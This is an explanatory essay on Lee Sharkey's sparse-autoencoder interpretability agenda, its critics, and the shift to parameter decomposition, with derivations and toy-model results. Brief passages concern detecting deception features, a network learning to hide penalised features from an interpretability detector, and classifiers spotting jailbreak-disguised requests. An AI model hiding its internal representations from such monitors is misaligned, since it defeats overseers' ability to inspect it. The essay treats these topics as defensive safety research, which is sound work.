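# Lee Sharkey's Sparsify agenda and the move from dictionary learning to parameter decomposition

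## The Sparsify agenda of April 2024

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. A network's internals consist of two sets of numbers, its parameters and its activations. The parameters are the learned weights, which stay the same for every input, while the activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, which introduces some of the later work described below, likens the parameters to program code and the activations to thoughts.

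In *Sparsify*, a plan posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 3 April, Sharkey (2024) proposed a way to understand whole networks through their activations. Lee Sharkey was then at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation he had co-founded. Filan (2025), in *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, introduced him as best known for early work on sparse autoencoders, the plan's main tool. By January 2025 Sharkey and his colleagues had turned from activations to parameters, which led to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026). The later methods kept the 2024 plan's standard for a good explanation but replaced sparse autoencoders.

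### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The activations at one layer of a network are a list of numbers, one per neuron, and the natural first step in interpreting them is to ask what each neuron responds to. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, a hypothesis that Elhage and colleagues developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). It holds that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as the gender of a noun) than it has dimensions, by letting the features' directions overlap. For example, a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can represent three features in it if they seldom occur together, because the overlap then rarely causes interference. Each neuron then helps represent several features.

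A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first in order to pull such features apart. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ of $D$ numbers into a code $z$ of $K$ numbers, with $K$ much larger than $D$. Its decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat h$ of the original vector. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), and with a purely linear decoder:

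$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

Here $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, for example one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that latent's direction. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and sparse dictionary learning is the general name for describing each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Training minimises a loss with two terms, in the most common version:

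$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second, known as the L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active latent. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the directions to compensate.

A toy case shows how the two terms interact. Take activations with two dimensions and a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with $\lambda$ = 0.1 and the biases at zero. The vector (1.2, 1.6) can be reconstructed exactly from the first two directions, with the code (1.2, 1.6, 0), or from the third alone, with the code (0, 0, 2). The first code has a loss of 0.28 and the second 0.20, so training favours the single latent. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.1975 when the third latent is 1.95, where the reconstruction error is 0.0025 and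 the penalty is 0.195. The SAE therefore undershoots the value of 2 needed for exact reconstruction, a fault that comes up again in the plan.

Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had written about taking features out of superposition with SAEs in 2022. Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and three others then applied the method to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They reported that their features were more interpretable than those from comparable methods, and that finding them took orders of magnitude less compute than training the original models. They also named a much more distant goal, "enumerative safety", in which a complete list of a model's features would guarantee that it had no dangerous behaviour such as deception.

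### What makes one description better than another

Sharkey compared mechanistic interpretability to recovering source code from a compiled program, and divided the work into three steps. Researchers first break the network into unlabelled mathematical parts (the mathematical description). They then work out what each part means or does (the semantic description). Finally, they validate the result by using it to make predictions. For example, if a direction has been labelled the "noun gender" feature, ablating (removing) it should leave the network unable to pick the right article for a noun. If the prediction fails, the researchers need better labels or different parts.

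Most of the plan concerns how to choose a network's parts, so Sharkey needed a way to compare methods for doing this. A full list of a network's weights describes it with perfect accuracy, but the list is not a useful explanation because it is far too long and has no semantic content. Sharkey therefore proposed judging methods by four quantities. Mathematical accuracy is how closely the parts reproduce the network's behaviour, and mathematical length is how many parts there are. Semantic accuracy is how well the conceptual model built on those parts predicts the network's behaviour, and semantic length is how many words or concepts that model uses. A method makes progress if it gives a shorter description at the same accuracy, or a more accurate one at the same length.

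The older candidates all do badly by this standard, for different reasons. Neurons give descriptions that are too long, especially semantic descriptions, which must list the many meanings of each polysemantic neuron. Matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition find a new set of directions in the activations. Sharkey allowed that they arguably shorten the mathematical description, but the directions are still polysemantic. Polytopes, the regions within which a network behaves like a single linear function, are in some sense truer to its nonlinear structure than directions are, but there are roughly exponentially more polytopes than neurons. Earlier researchers had grouped polytopes by clustering. Sharkey objected that clusters, unlike latents, do not combine, so a new mixture of familiar things needs a new cluster.

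An SAE's loss function, by contrast, closely resembles the standard. The reconstruction term rewards mathematical accuracy and the sparsity term rewards using few parts for any one input, but neither term measures meaning. Sharkey acknowledged that he had no formal reason to expect sparse parts to have short semantic descriptions. He had only observed that they seemed to, and he relied on what he called "a vague assumption" that real data contain sparse features. He said he would support work that examined the assumption critically, since it might lead to a better criterion than sparsity or a better method than SAEs.

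The plan's other commitment was to map a network's structure before forming hypotheses about it. Much earlier research had started with a human hypothesis. Sharkey's example was a well-known study of how the language model GPT-2 small works out which person in a sentence is the indirect object. The researchers had picked the task, built a dataset for it, and looked for the attention heads responsible. Sharkey thought the work was solid but doubted that the task matches a real division in the network's computation, or that attention heads at particular positions are the network's basic units. He preferred the approach of genomics and other data-heavy sciences, in which researchers first map the structure in a very large unlabelled dataset and then form hypotheses. Researchers would still test hypotheses, but later in the process. SAEs suited this approach because they need no labels and can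 run over a whole network and a broad dataset.

### From better dictionaries to a decompiled network

The plan has five objectives. Sharkey gave dates for them, which he described as high-variance estimates. He meant the dates for a community of researchers, because he thought no single team could carry out the whole plan.

| Objective | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Improved SAEs | At once | 1 year |
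| Decompiled networks | In 2 months | 1.5 years |
| Abstraction into circuits | In 3 months | 2 years |
| Deep description | In 6 months | Open-ended |
| Safety applications | In 6 months | Open-ended |

The first objective was largely to fix known problems with SAEs. Researchers had no agreed way to tell a good SAE from a bad one. The standard loss only rewards reconstructing one layer's activations, so it doesn't guarantee that the directions an SAE finds matter to the network's later computation. In toy datasets where the true features are known, the L1 penalty leads to too many latents. SAEs also systematically underestimate how strongly a feature is present, as in the example above. Sharkey's collaborators had early remedies for each of these last three problems, though he called their success in reducing the underestimation modest. Training also involved costly trial and error over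 settings, which might become prohibitive for the largest models.

The most serious item was attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Other researchers had shown that SAEs work reasonably well on the outputs of these layers, but what happens inside them was still unclear, partly because several attention heads can share a job in a kind of superposition. Two of Sharkey's collaborations were working on this. Chris Mathwin's group had a modified attention block that resolved one form of the problem in a toy model. Keith Wynroe was training sparse latents to reproduce the attention pattern, aiming to factor the result into separate "jobs". Sharkey wrote that the second objective could not be completed without a satisfying way to decompose attention.

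The second objective, the decompiled network, is central to the plan. It is a version of the original network with superposition removed, so that it computes with interpretable features throughout. An SAE alone can't produce this, because it can identify the features present at layer 5 and those present at layer 6, but not how the first set produces the second. For that, Sharkey turned to transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a different set of activations from the ones they receive.

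Researchers first train an SAE at every layer, ideally with a loss that also measures the effect on later layers, so that the latents are ones the network uses. Between each pair of adjacent layers, they then train a transcoder that takes the latents active in the earlier layer and predicts those active in the later one. The transcoders can then pass latents from layer to layer without converting them back into the original neurons. This chain of transcoders is the decompiled network, and it is trained to match the original network's outputs and intermediate latents.

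A transcoder could be a plain matrix, but Sharkey leaned, speculatively, towards making it an SAE with its own sparse latents. These would be "interaction features", each representing a combination of earlier latents that activates a particular combination of later ones. Researchers could read the strength of the influence from the transcoder's weights, without a separate intervention experiment for each connection. If this worked, Sharkey hoped that developers of large models would routinely produce a decompiled version alongside the original. Auditors could then run standard tests on the decompiled version, and regulators could eventually require particular internal properties.

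The third objective was to group the parts of a decompiled network, since there might still be too many for anyone to take in. Sharkey uses "circuit" to mean a set of interacting features across several layers that activate together to do one thing. He suggested finding circuits with "meta-SAEs", which would take the interaction features of all layers side by side and look for groups that often fire together. He noted in a footnote that the inputs to a meta-SAE might be too wide to compute with, and that other methods might fit the problem better because both the groups and the things being grouped are sparse.

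The fourth objective, deep description, is the first in the plan to address what features mean. Automated labelling at the time described a neuron by the inputs that activated it or the outputs it led to. Sharkey called such labels shallow and wanted descriptions that also cover how features affect one another. His example was a study of curve detectors in an image network, which had traced the weights and found that a detector for one orientation is also inhibited by curves of the opposite orientation. To automate this, he sketched a procedure that passes forwards through the layers, explaining features by their causes, then backwards, explaining them by their effects. It repeats both passes so that each round can use the labels from the last. He noted that the word "explain" glosses over most of the difficulty, and he expected the eventual procedure to look quite different.

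The fifth objective covers safety applications. Evaluators could search for inputs that produce worrying combinations of internal features, such as ones involved in deception, even where the model's visible behaviour shows no sign of them. They could also predict a capability from the presence of its components before anyone had found a prompt to elicit it. Developers could remove specific knowledge from a model or compare alignment methods by their internal effects.

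The last use on the list is to add a penalty to the training loss for bad features that researchers can detect. This is the most delicate use because the network might learn to represent the same thing in a form the detector misses. Sharkey considered it an open question whether any interpretability method would survive this pressure. He thought that experiments could probably settle it before anyone needed the technique for highly capable models.

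### The objections in the comments

The discussion under the post focused on the two assumptions that the rest of the agenda depended on: that SAEs were good enough to build on, and that they shorten descriptions at all.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought the plan took the first for granted. He offered to bet against the claim that mild changes to SAEs would let researchers produce succinct, human-understandable explanations recovering more than 75% of the training compute of a model's components. To calculate this percentage, researchers replace the components with the explanations, measure how well the resulting model performs, and estimate what share of the original training compute would have been enough to reach that performance. The measure does not use reconstruction error directly. To be persuaded, Greenblatt wanted either a practical task on which SAEs clearly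 worked, or a 75% score on even a tiny part of a realistic language model after a huge amount of labour.

Sharkey replied that he was not convinced SAEs were the ultimate solution either. He considered them the best available tool and thought that science often gains from pushing imperfect tools. He also pointed out that the post itself calls for better methods, though he conceded that the rest of it suggests SAEs can advance the work. He then asked whether Greenblatt doubted that any method could meet the 75% mark or objected to the goal itself. Greenblatt saw no clear reason to think meeting the mark was impossible. He estimated about a 5% chance of full success before AI massively speeds up the research, and perhaps 10% before AI makes human researchers obsolete, but still thought the work a decent bet. He worried that many people believed the field was much further along than its results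 showed.

The evidence on SAEs favours Greenblatt's caution. Bushnaq reported in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one state-of-the-art SAE at one layer usually makes a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth of the compute. An explanation written in terms of those latents could hardly recover three quarters.

Greenblatt also argued, more generally, that a full explanation of a network's behaviour should be about as large as the network. For a 10-terabyte model, the explanation would be as long as about 10 million copies of *Moby Dick*, or 100,000 if human concepts made it a hundred times shorter. Sharkey found this reasonable. He suggested that AI systems would do most of the reading, and that the accuracy required depends on the use. Auditing a model for deception might involve explaining only 0.0001% of it, whereas a method that has to keep working when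 the model is trained against it might need to explain nearly all of it.

A commenter whom Sharkey addressed as Erik questioned the second assumption. An SAE activates fewer parts per input, but it has more parts in total than the layer has neurons, and it reconstructs activations imperfectly. Erik could not see how this made the description shorter in any meaningful sense. With enough latents, an SAE could assign one to every input, which would be as sparse as possible but useless. If some loss of accuracy is acceptable, one could get a shorter description by training a smaller model.

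Sharkey answered that the description should cover the network together with its dataset. If superposition is real, a network does different computations on different inputs, depending on which features are present, so listing the weights leaves out most of what happens. A full record would include every weight's interaction with every input, so it grows with the size of the network multiplied by the size of the dataset. An SAE-based description replaces this record with a short list of active latents for each input. Sharkey's answer also rules out Erik's limiting case of one latent per input, because that description grows in step with the dataset and reuses no latents across inputs. Sharkey could also argue that if the smaller model performs as well, it presumably packs more computation into superposition, so the description of what it does on the data is no shorter.

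Erik accepted this as a clearer statement of the claim but said the argument still needed to define which "parts" a description may use, when a part counts as "active", and how to compress the resulting lists. Without these definitions, nobody could compute the length of an SAE's description and compare it with a rival's. Sharkey agreed that a formal version would be desirable, perhaps in terms of Turing machines, but said he did not feel well placed to write one. That October, he and two co-authors took up part of the problem in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), which treated SAEs as lossy compression schemes for activations. They found that optimising naively for reconstruction and sparsity favours extremely wide and sparse SAEs, which is in the direction of Erik's limiting case.

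## Why the team turned away from sparse autoencoders

For most of 2024 Sharkey and his collaborators worked on the plan's first objective, better SAEs. They partly fixed some of the known faults. In the process, they also found evidence that an SAE's latents depend heavily on its training loss and dictionary size, and may not be the units the network computes with. In January 2025 the team published a method that did not use SAEs.

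### A year of work on better SAEs

The simplest fault to explain was the underestimation of feature strengths, known as feature suppression. Wright (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived it from a case with a single feature that is either absent (0) or present (1). If the SAE gives the feature a strength of $a$ when it is present, the loss on those inputs is

$$(a-1)^2 + ca$$

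where $c$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. The minimum is at $a = 1 - c/2$, so the SAE always falls short of the true value of 1. With a feature of any other strength, the shortfall is the same constant amount. Weak features therefore lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones, and the weakest disappear.

Wright, whom Sharkey was supervising, then trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small language model. At every layer but the last, the reconstructed vectors were on average less than 90% as long as the originals. To correct this, he froze the encoder, so that the same latents would fire on the same inputs, and retrained the decoder without the sparsity penalty. This removed 9% of the squared error and 24% of the damage that inserting the SAE did to the model's predictions (measured by perplexity). Most of the damage remained, so suppression could not account for all of it. *Improving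 Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* offered a more thorough remedy, using separate parts of the SAE to determine which latents are active and how strong they are.

The standard loss also left open whether the network uses the directions an SAE finds. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the training target to address this. They put the SAE's output in place of the real activations in GPT-2 small, ran the rest of the model with its weights frozen, and penalised any difference between the resulting predictions and the original ones. The loss became

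$$L = KL(\hat y, y) + \phi \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $KL$ measures the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities and $\phi$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. An SAE trained this way might reach the right predictions through computations that the original model doesn't perform. A second version therefore also penalised differences in the activations of later layers.

The team compared three SAEs that raised the model's prediction loss, normally 3.139, by similar amounts:

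| Training target | Active latents per token | Latents in use overall | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (standard) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needed at least about twice as many latents per token as the other two. Braun and colleagues concluded that it must be learning features other than those most important to the network's performance. Its latents also pointed in more similar directions, a sign that it was drawing fine distinctions that the network may not need. Training it on twice the data, or with a larger dictionary, did not noticeably reduce the difference. The new methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. When predictions were the only training target, activations in later layers also differed much more from the originals, which justified the worry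 about different computations. These results are strong evidence against the standard loss, but not against dictionaries, since the better SAEs were dictionaries too.

The size of the dictionary was a harder problem. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2023 that a smaller dictionary had one latent for base64 text (a way of encoding data as characters), while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. This effect, called feature splitting, can reveal a real distinction, but it can also produce dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts. The standard loss has no term that distinguishes the two cases.

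*Interpretability as Compression* proposed description length as a way to tell them apart. If $L_0$ latents out of a dictionary of $D$ are active, and each strength takes $B$ bits to record, then the description of one token needs at most about

$$L_0 (B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. The logarithm is the cost of specifying which latents are active. A larger dictionary can reduce $L_0$, but it makes each active latent more expensive to name. For a typical GPT-2 SAE, with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits for each strength, the total is 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 for the raw activations. For a dictionary with one latent for every possible input, which was Erik's limiting case, the paper gives 13,993 bits, although its own formula yields only about 2,000. The ordinary SAE is the shortest on either figure, but it is also the only one of the three that loses information.

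The paper's toy case shows that increasing sparsity can lengthen the description. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. With one latent for each, an average of 0.20 latents are active. Adding a third latent that fires in place of the other two when both features are present lowers the average to 0.19, which reduces the sparsity penalty. But the description grows from 0.938 bits to 0.954, because it now has to cover a third latent. If 90% of the inputs with A also had B, the third latent would still reduce the sparsity penalty, but it would also shorten the description to about 0.60 bits.

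The same thing happened with images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with equal reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description learned something like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs learned near-copies of whole digits, and less sparse ones learned small fragments.

If sparsity rewards compounds, the latents of large SAEs for language models should contain them too. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce et al., 2024) and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025), both co-authored by Sharkey, looked for them. They illustrate the problem with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents and use two for a blue square, while a larger one can learn all nine combinations and use just one. The larger SAE is sparser, but its latents no longer show that blue squares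 and blue circles share a colour.

To take such compounds apart, the researchers trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first, using each latent's direction as one training example. They called it a meta-SAE, a name the Sparsify plan had used for a different tool, which was meant to group features into circuits. The first SAE had 49,152 latents from GPT-2 small, and the meta-SAE described each one using about four of its own 2,304 latents.

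Their best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, which broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Most of these apply whenever Einstein comes up, so a single latent that covers them all incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than several separate ones. To test the decompositions more widely, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents are clearly informative, but the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so a list of meta-latents doesn't fully describe a latent like the Einstein one.

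Leask and colleagues also found that small dictionaries miss some of the information in large ones, rather than just representing it more coarsely. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. Judging by the similarity of their directions, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no counterpart in the smaller one.

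Small SAEs therefore miss features, and large ones contain features that combine simpler ones. The researchers asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They concluded that no single dictionary size is likely to find such a set. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they were unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They advised looking for other methods or choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

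### The reasons given in January 2025

Sharkey and his colleagues at Apollo decided to look for another method. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) explained what they thought was wrong with dictionary learning and introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which splits up a network's parameters directly. Sharkey later told Filan that the paper combined his doubts about SAEs with Lucius Bushnaq's separate thinking about a possible foundation for decomposing networks.

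Some of the stated reasons came directly from the work of 2024. SAEs leave significant reconstruction errors, and an explanation built on latents omits whatever the latents fail to capture. SAEs also do not find canonical units, and sparsity may be a poor proxy for interpretability when researchers push it far enough. On this last point the team could cite other groups' work as well as its own. *A is for Absorption* describes latents that appear to stand for a general concept but fail to fire on some instances of it because a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for mathematics might not fire on some passages about algebra. The study attributes this fault to the pursuit of sparsity.

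A deeper objection concerned feature geometry, the arrangement of latents' directions relative to one another. The Einstein latent points in a similar direction to latents for German things and for physics. If latents were the basic units of the computation, this pattern would have no obvious explanation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues suggested that the Einstein direction lies near the physics directions because the network applies physics-related mechanisms to whatever lies there. Sharkey later gave Filan a German version of the example, with Einstein, Munich and lederhosen. He admitted that the new approach might only postpone the problem, since the mechanisms could have an unexplained geometry of their own. The team had no experiment on this question, so the argument identifies something dictionary learning leaves unexplained but doesn't show that parameter decomposition can explain it.

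Connections between layers were a problem for the plan's second objective, the decompiled network. Training makes latents fire rarely, but it doesn't push each latent to depend on only a few in the layer before, so the links between layers could be dense. Feature splitting makes this worse, because doubling the size of the dictionaries at two adjacent layers quadruples the number of possible links between them. The plan called for short and accurate descriptions, but Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues pointed out that even a layer that performs one simple linear operation could end up with a very long one.

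The last objection was that dictionary learning needed a different adaptation for each part of a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025), a review, collected evidence that individual attention heads, like neurons, are polysemantic, and that some representations may span several layers. An SAE trained at one site captures only part of such a representation. Sharkey had been working on decomposing attention with Chris Mathwin, Keith Wynroe and Felix Biggs. He told Filan that adding an SAE in one place and a transcoder in another could make some progress, but that "it just didn't feel conceptually very satisfying". He wanted a method that would work unchanged on any architecture.

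### The reasons given afterwards

In the June 2025 interview with Filan, Sharkey made a more general argument, that APD focuses on computations whereas SAEs focus on their results. He thought that a researcher looking for deception in a model could make more robust claims by studying the parameters responsible, because the parameters stay the same on new inputs. The January paper had already described parameter components as steps in the network's algorithm, but the claim that computations are more fundamental than representations came later, in Sharkey (2025), *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. The advantage is a matter of degree, because APD also needs data to find which components matter, and Sharkey agreed that a different set of inputs could lead to a different decomposition.

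The post borrows its framework from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who held that a field enters a crisis when it accumulates too many anomalies its methods can't resolve. Sharkey listed most of the January objections as anomalies and gave more prominence to others, such as having no satisfactory definition of a "feature" and no general way to tell where a multidimensional feature begins and ends. He added mixed results on practical tasks. In his view, the "straw that broke the camel's back" was a report from Google DeepMind. That report came out after the APD paper, so it can't have been a reason for the original change.

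In that report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They compared classifiers built on SAE latents with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the raw activations, and tested both on kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. The linear probes were nearly perfect. A classifier using a single latent could not fit even the training data. One using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than those trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

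Other studies also found problems with SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple baselines could match SAEs even on tasks where SAEs had first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. More recently, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading SAE designs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, so good reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

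### The case for staying with dictionary learning

Other researchers drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool because they had found them helpful for debugging datasets. They doubted that a model has a single true set of concepts to find, and thought a decent approximation might be enough for many safety purposes. Their next topics included comparing models with one another and studying models deliberately trained to deceive, but not parameter decomposition. A later essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, urged the field to judge its work by results on safety-relevant tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this favors work that beats a baseline, whether or not it produces any understanding. Sharkey's aim of explaining whole networks is hard to justify by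 the pragmatic standard but makes sense if understanding is the goal.

Many of the faults may also be repairable. Gated SAEs reduce suppression, end-to-end training favours directions that affect the output, and minimising description length can limit needless splitting. *OrtSAE*, a newer design, penalises latents for pointing in similar directions, to reduce both absorption and compounds like "blue square". Smith and colleagues were encouraged that the Matryoshka SAE had made substantial progress on the same two faults with a fairly small change to the loss.

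The most ambitious answer came from Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues built a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single latent can then represent a computation spread over several layers. They used these latents to draw attribution graphs, which trace how the active latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through latents for Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas latents with ones for California changed the answer to Sacramento.

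This answers much of the objection about cross-layer structure, and it makes dense connections manageable on a single prompt, because researchers can prune the graph to its strongest links. But the graphs still take the attention patterns as given, without explaining how the model computes them, and they include error terms for whatever the latents fail to reconstruct. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Sharkey praised the work and agreed that there was still real progress to make with dictionary learning, but he thought the available treatments of attention and cross-layer structure were partial and did not fit together.

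In a comment on Sharkey's post, the researcher Adam Shai questioned whether parameter decomposition was so different from dictionary learning. He rewrote part of the argument with activations in place of parameters and thought it worked about as well. Another commenter asked what would happen if researchers could explain many of the parameter components but could not explain one large one, a problem much like an SAE's missing features. Sharkey replied to Shai that parameter decomposition was bound to resemble dictionary learning because he and his colleagues had designed it mainly to fix dictionary learning's anomalies. He still thought the two differed in important ways, but he conceded in the post that the existing methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to show this in practice.

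## Decomposing the parameters of small models, 2025

APD starts by putting all of a network's weights into one long list, so a network with a million weights is a single vector in a million-dimensional parameter space. Training starts from a random vector in this space and changes it step by step. Braun and colleagues therefore thought it natural to look for the network's mechanisms in the same space, as vectors that add up to the trained network's vector.

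### Mechanisms as vectors

Their example is a network that has memorised the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they form one vector in parameter space. When the network uses the fact, changing the weights along this vector changes the output. On all other inputs, removing the vector should not change the output.

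This definition rules out very little in advance. A vector can cover parts of several neurons, attention heads or layers, and a network can contain more such vectors than it has neurons, as superposition seems to require. A single vector can act on several dimensions, for example by rotating a plane. Braun and colleagues also defined a "feature" as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would count as a feature only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to that combination.

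There are endless ways to write a network's parameter vector as a sum of components, so the team set three requirements. The components must be faithful, meaning that they sum to the network's parameters. They must be minimal, meaning that the network needs as few of them as possible to produce its output on any given input. They must also be simple, meaning that each has a low rank and covers few layers. A matrix of rank one, the simplest kind, reads a single direction from its input and writes to a single direction in its output. Sharkey told Filan that without the simplicity requirement, one component equal to the whole network would meet the other two.

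The demands come from a formula for description length. With $C$ components, and $\alpha$ bits to record each number, the description of what the network does on input $x$ takes

$$\sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

bits, where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$. Suppose that $C$ is 1,024 and $\alpha$ is 8. Two rank-one components that always activate together cost 36 bits, while a single rank-two component that does the work of both costs 26, so merging them is better. But if most inputs need only one of the two, keeping them apart is better, because one alone costs 18. The value of $\alpha$ therefore sets the resolution. At zero, everything merges back into the original network, and at very high values every component has rank one.

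Filan asked whether the method assumes that a network has one true decomposition. Sharkey was undecided. He said that even for a network designed by hand, the designer's account may just be the shortest explanation available, not the only true one.

### How APD works

Researchers cannot minimise the description length directly, because ranks and counts change in jumps and give gradient descent nothing to follow. APD replaces it with three losses. It starts with random components $P_1,\dots,P_C$, each as large as the network's full parameter vector $\theta^*$, and the faithfulness loss pushes their sum towards that vector:

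$$L_{\text{faithfulness}}=\sum_i\Big(\theta^*_i-\sum_c P_{c,i}\Big)^2$$

APD then has to work out which components matter on a given input. Testing every combination of ablations would take far too many runs, so it runs the original network once and uses gradients to estimate the effect of each component:

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i\frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta^*)}{\partial\theta_i}P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

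The inner sum estimates how much output $o$ would change if the component were missing, and the rest of the formula averages this over all $d$ outputs to give the component's attribution.

Next, APD adds up only the $k$ components with the highest attributions and runs the network again with this smaller parameter vector, $\kappa(x)$. The minimality loss is the difference $D$ between the two outputs:

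$$L_{\text{minimality}}=D\big(f(x,\theta^*),\,f(x,\kappa(x))\big)$$

Training on this loss makes the chosen components better at reproducing the output by themselves. In practice, APD picks the highest attributions across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others. In some experiments, the team also required the two runs to have similar hidden activations, for the same reason as in end-to-end SAE training.

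The simplicity loss stands in for rank. Every matrix has a set of singular values, and its rank is the number of them that are not zero. APD penalises the singular values $\lambda$ of the active components, a measure based on the Schatten norm:

$$L_{\text{simplicity}}=\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The exponent $p$ is at most 1, and the team used 0.9 in most experiments. At that value, a matrix with one singular value of 1 has a penalty of 1, while an equally large matrix with two singular values of 0.71 has a penalty of about 1.5. The penalty therefore favours matrices that act on fewer directions.

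### The toy models

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they thought they knew the right answer. The simplest compresses five inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b)$$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. Each of the five columns of $W$ represents one input feature as a direction in the two-dimensional space, and after training the columns form a regular pentagon.

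Suppose each column has length 1 and every entry of $b$ is −0.31. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, then $W^\top Wx$ is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31), and the output is (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). If every column of $W$ except the first is then set to zero, the product becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) but the output stays the same, so the other four columns had no effect on the output for this input. The natural mechanisms are therefore five matrices, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. They all have rank one, and they sum to $W$. Singular value decomposition cannot find them, because it splits a matrix of rank two into at most two pieces.

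APD found all five. The average cosine similarity between the learned columns and the true ones was 0.998, where 1 means identical directions. However, the learned columns were on average only 0.893 times as long, a shrinkage much like feature suppression in SAEs. In a larger version, with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the length ratio 0.935. The small version was harder to decompose because its features interfere with one another more. APD worked on it only when the team calculated attributions from the learned components instead of the original network.

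The next model was meant to compute more functions than it has neurons. It has 100 inputs and 50 neurons, and must output $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input. APD learned a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used roughly the same neurons as the original network did for that function. The team then switched off half of the components at random. The output barely changed if the components for the active inputs stayed on, but it changed a lot if they were switched off.

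However, some components partly computed a second function, and the choice of $k$ made this hard to avoid. When the team allowed an average of 1.28 active components per input, APD spread some functions over several components. When they lowered the average to 1, more components combined two functions. In a version of the model with its neurons split between two layers, APD still found components that spanned both layers, but more of them combined two functions. In its summary of the work, Apollo Research said it suspected that the top-$k$ rule caused this mixing.

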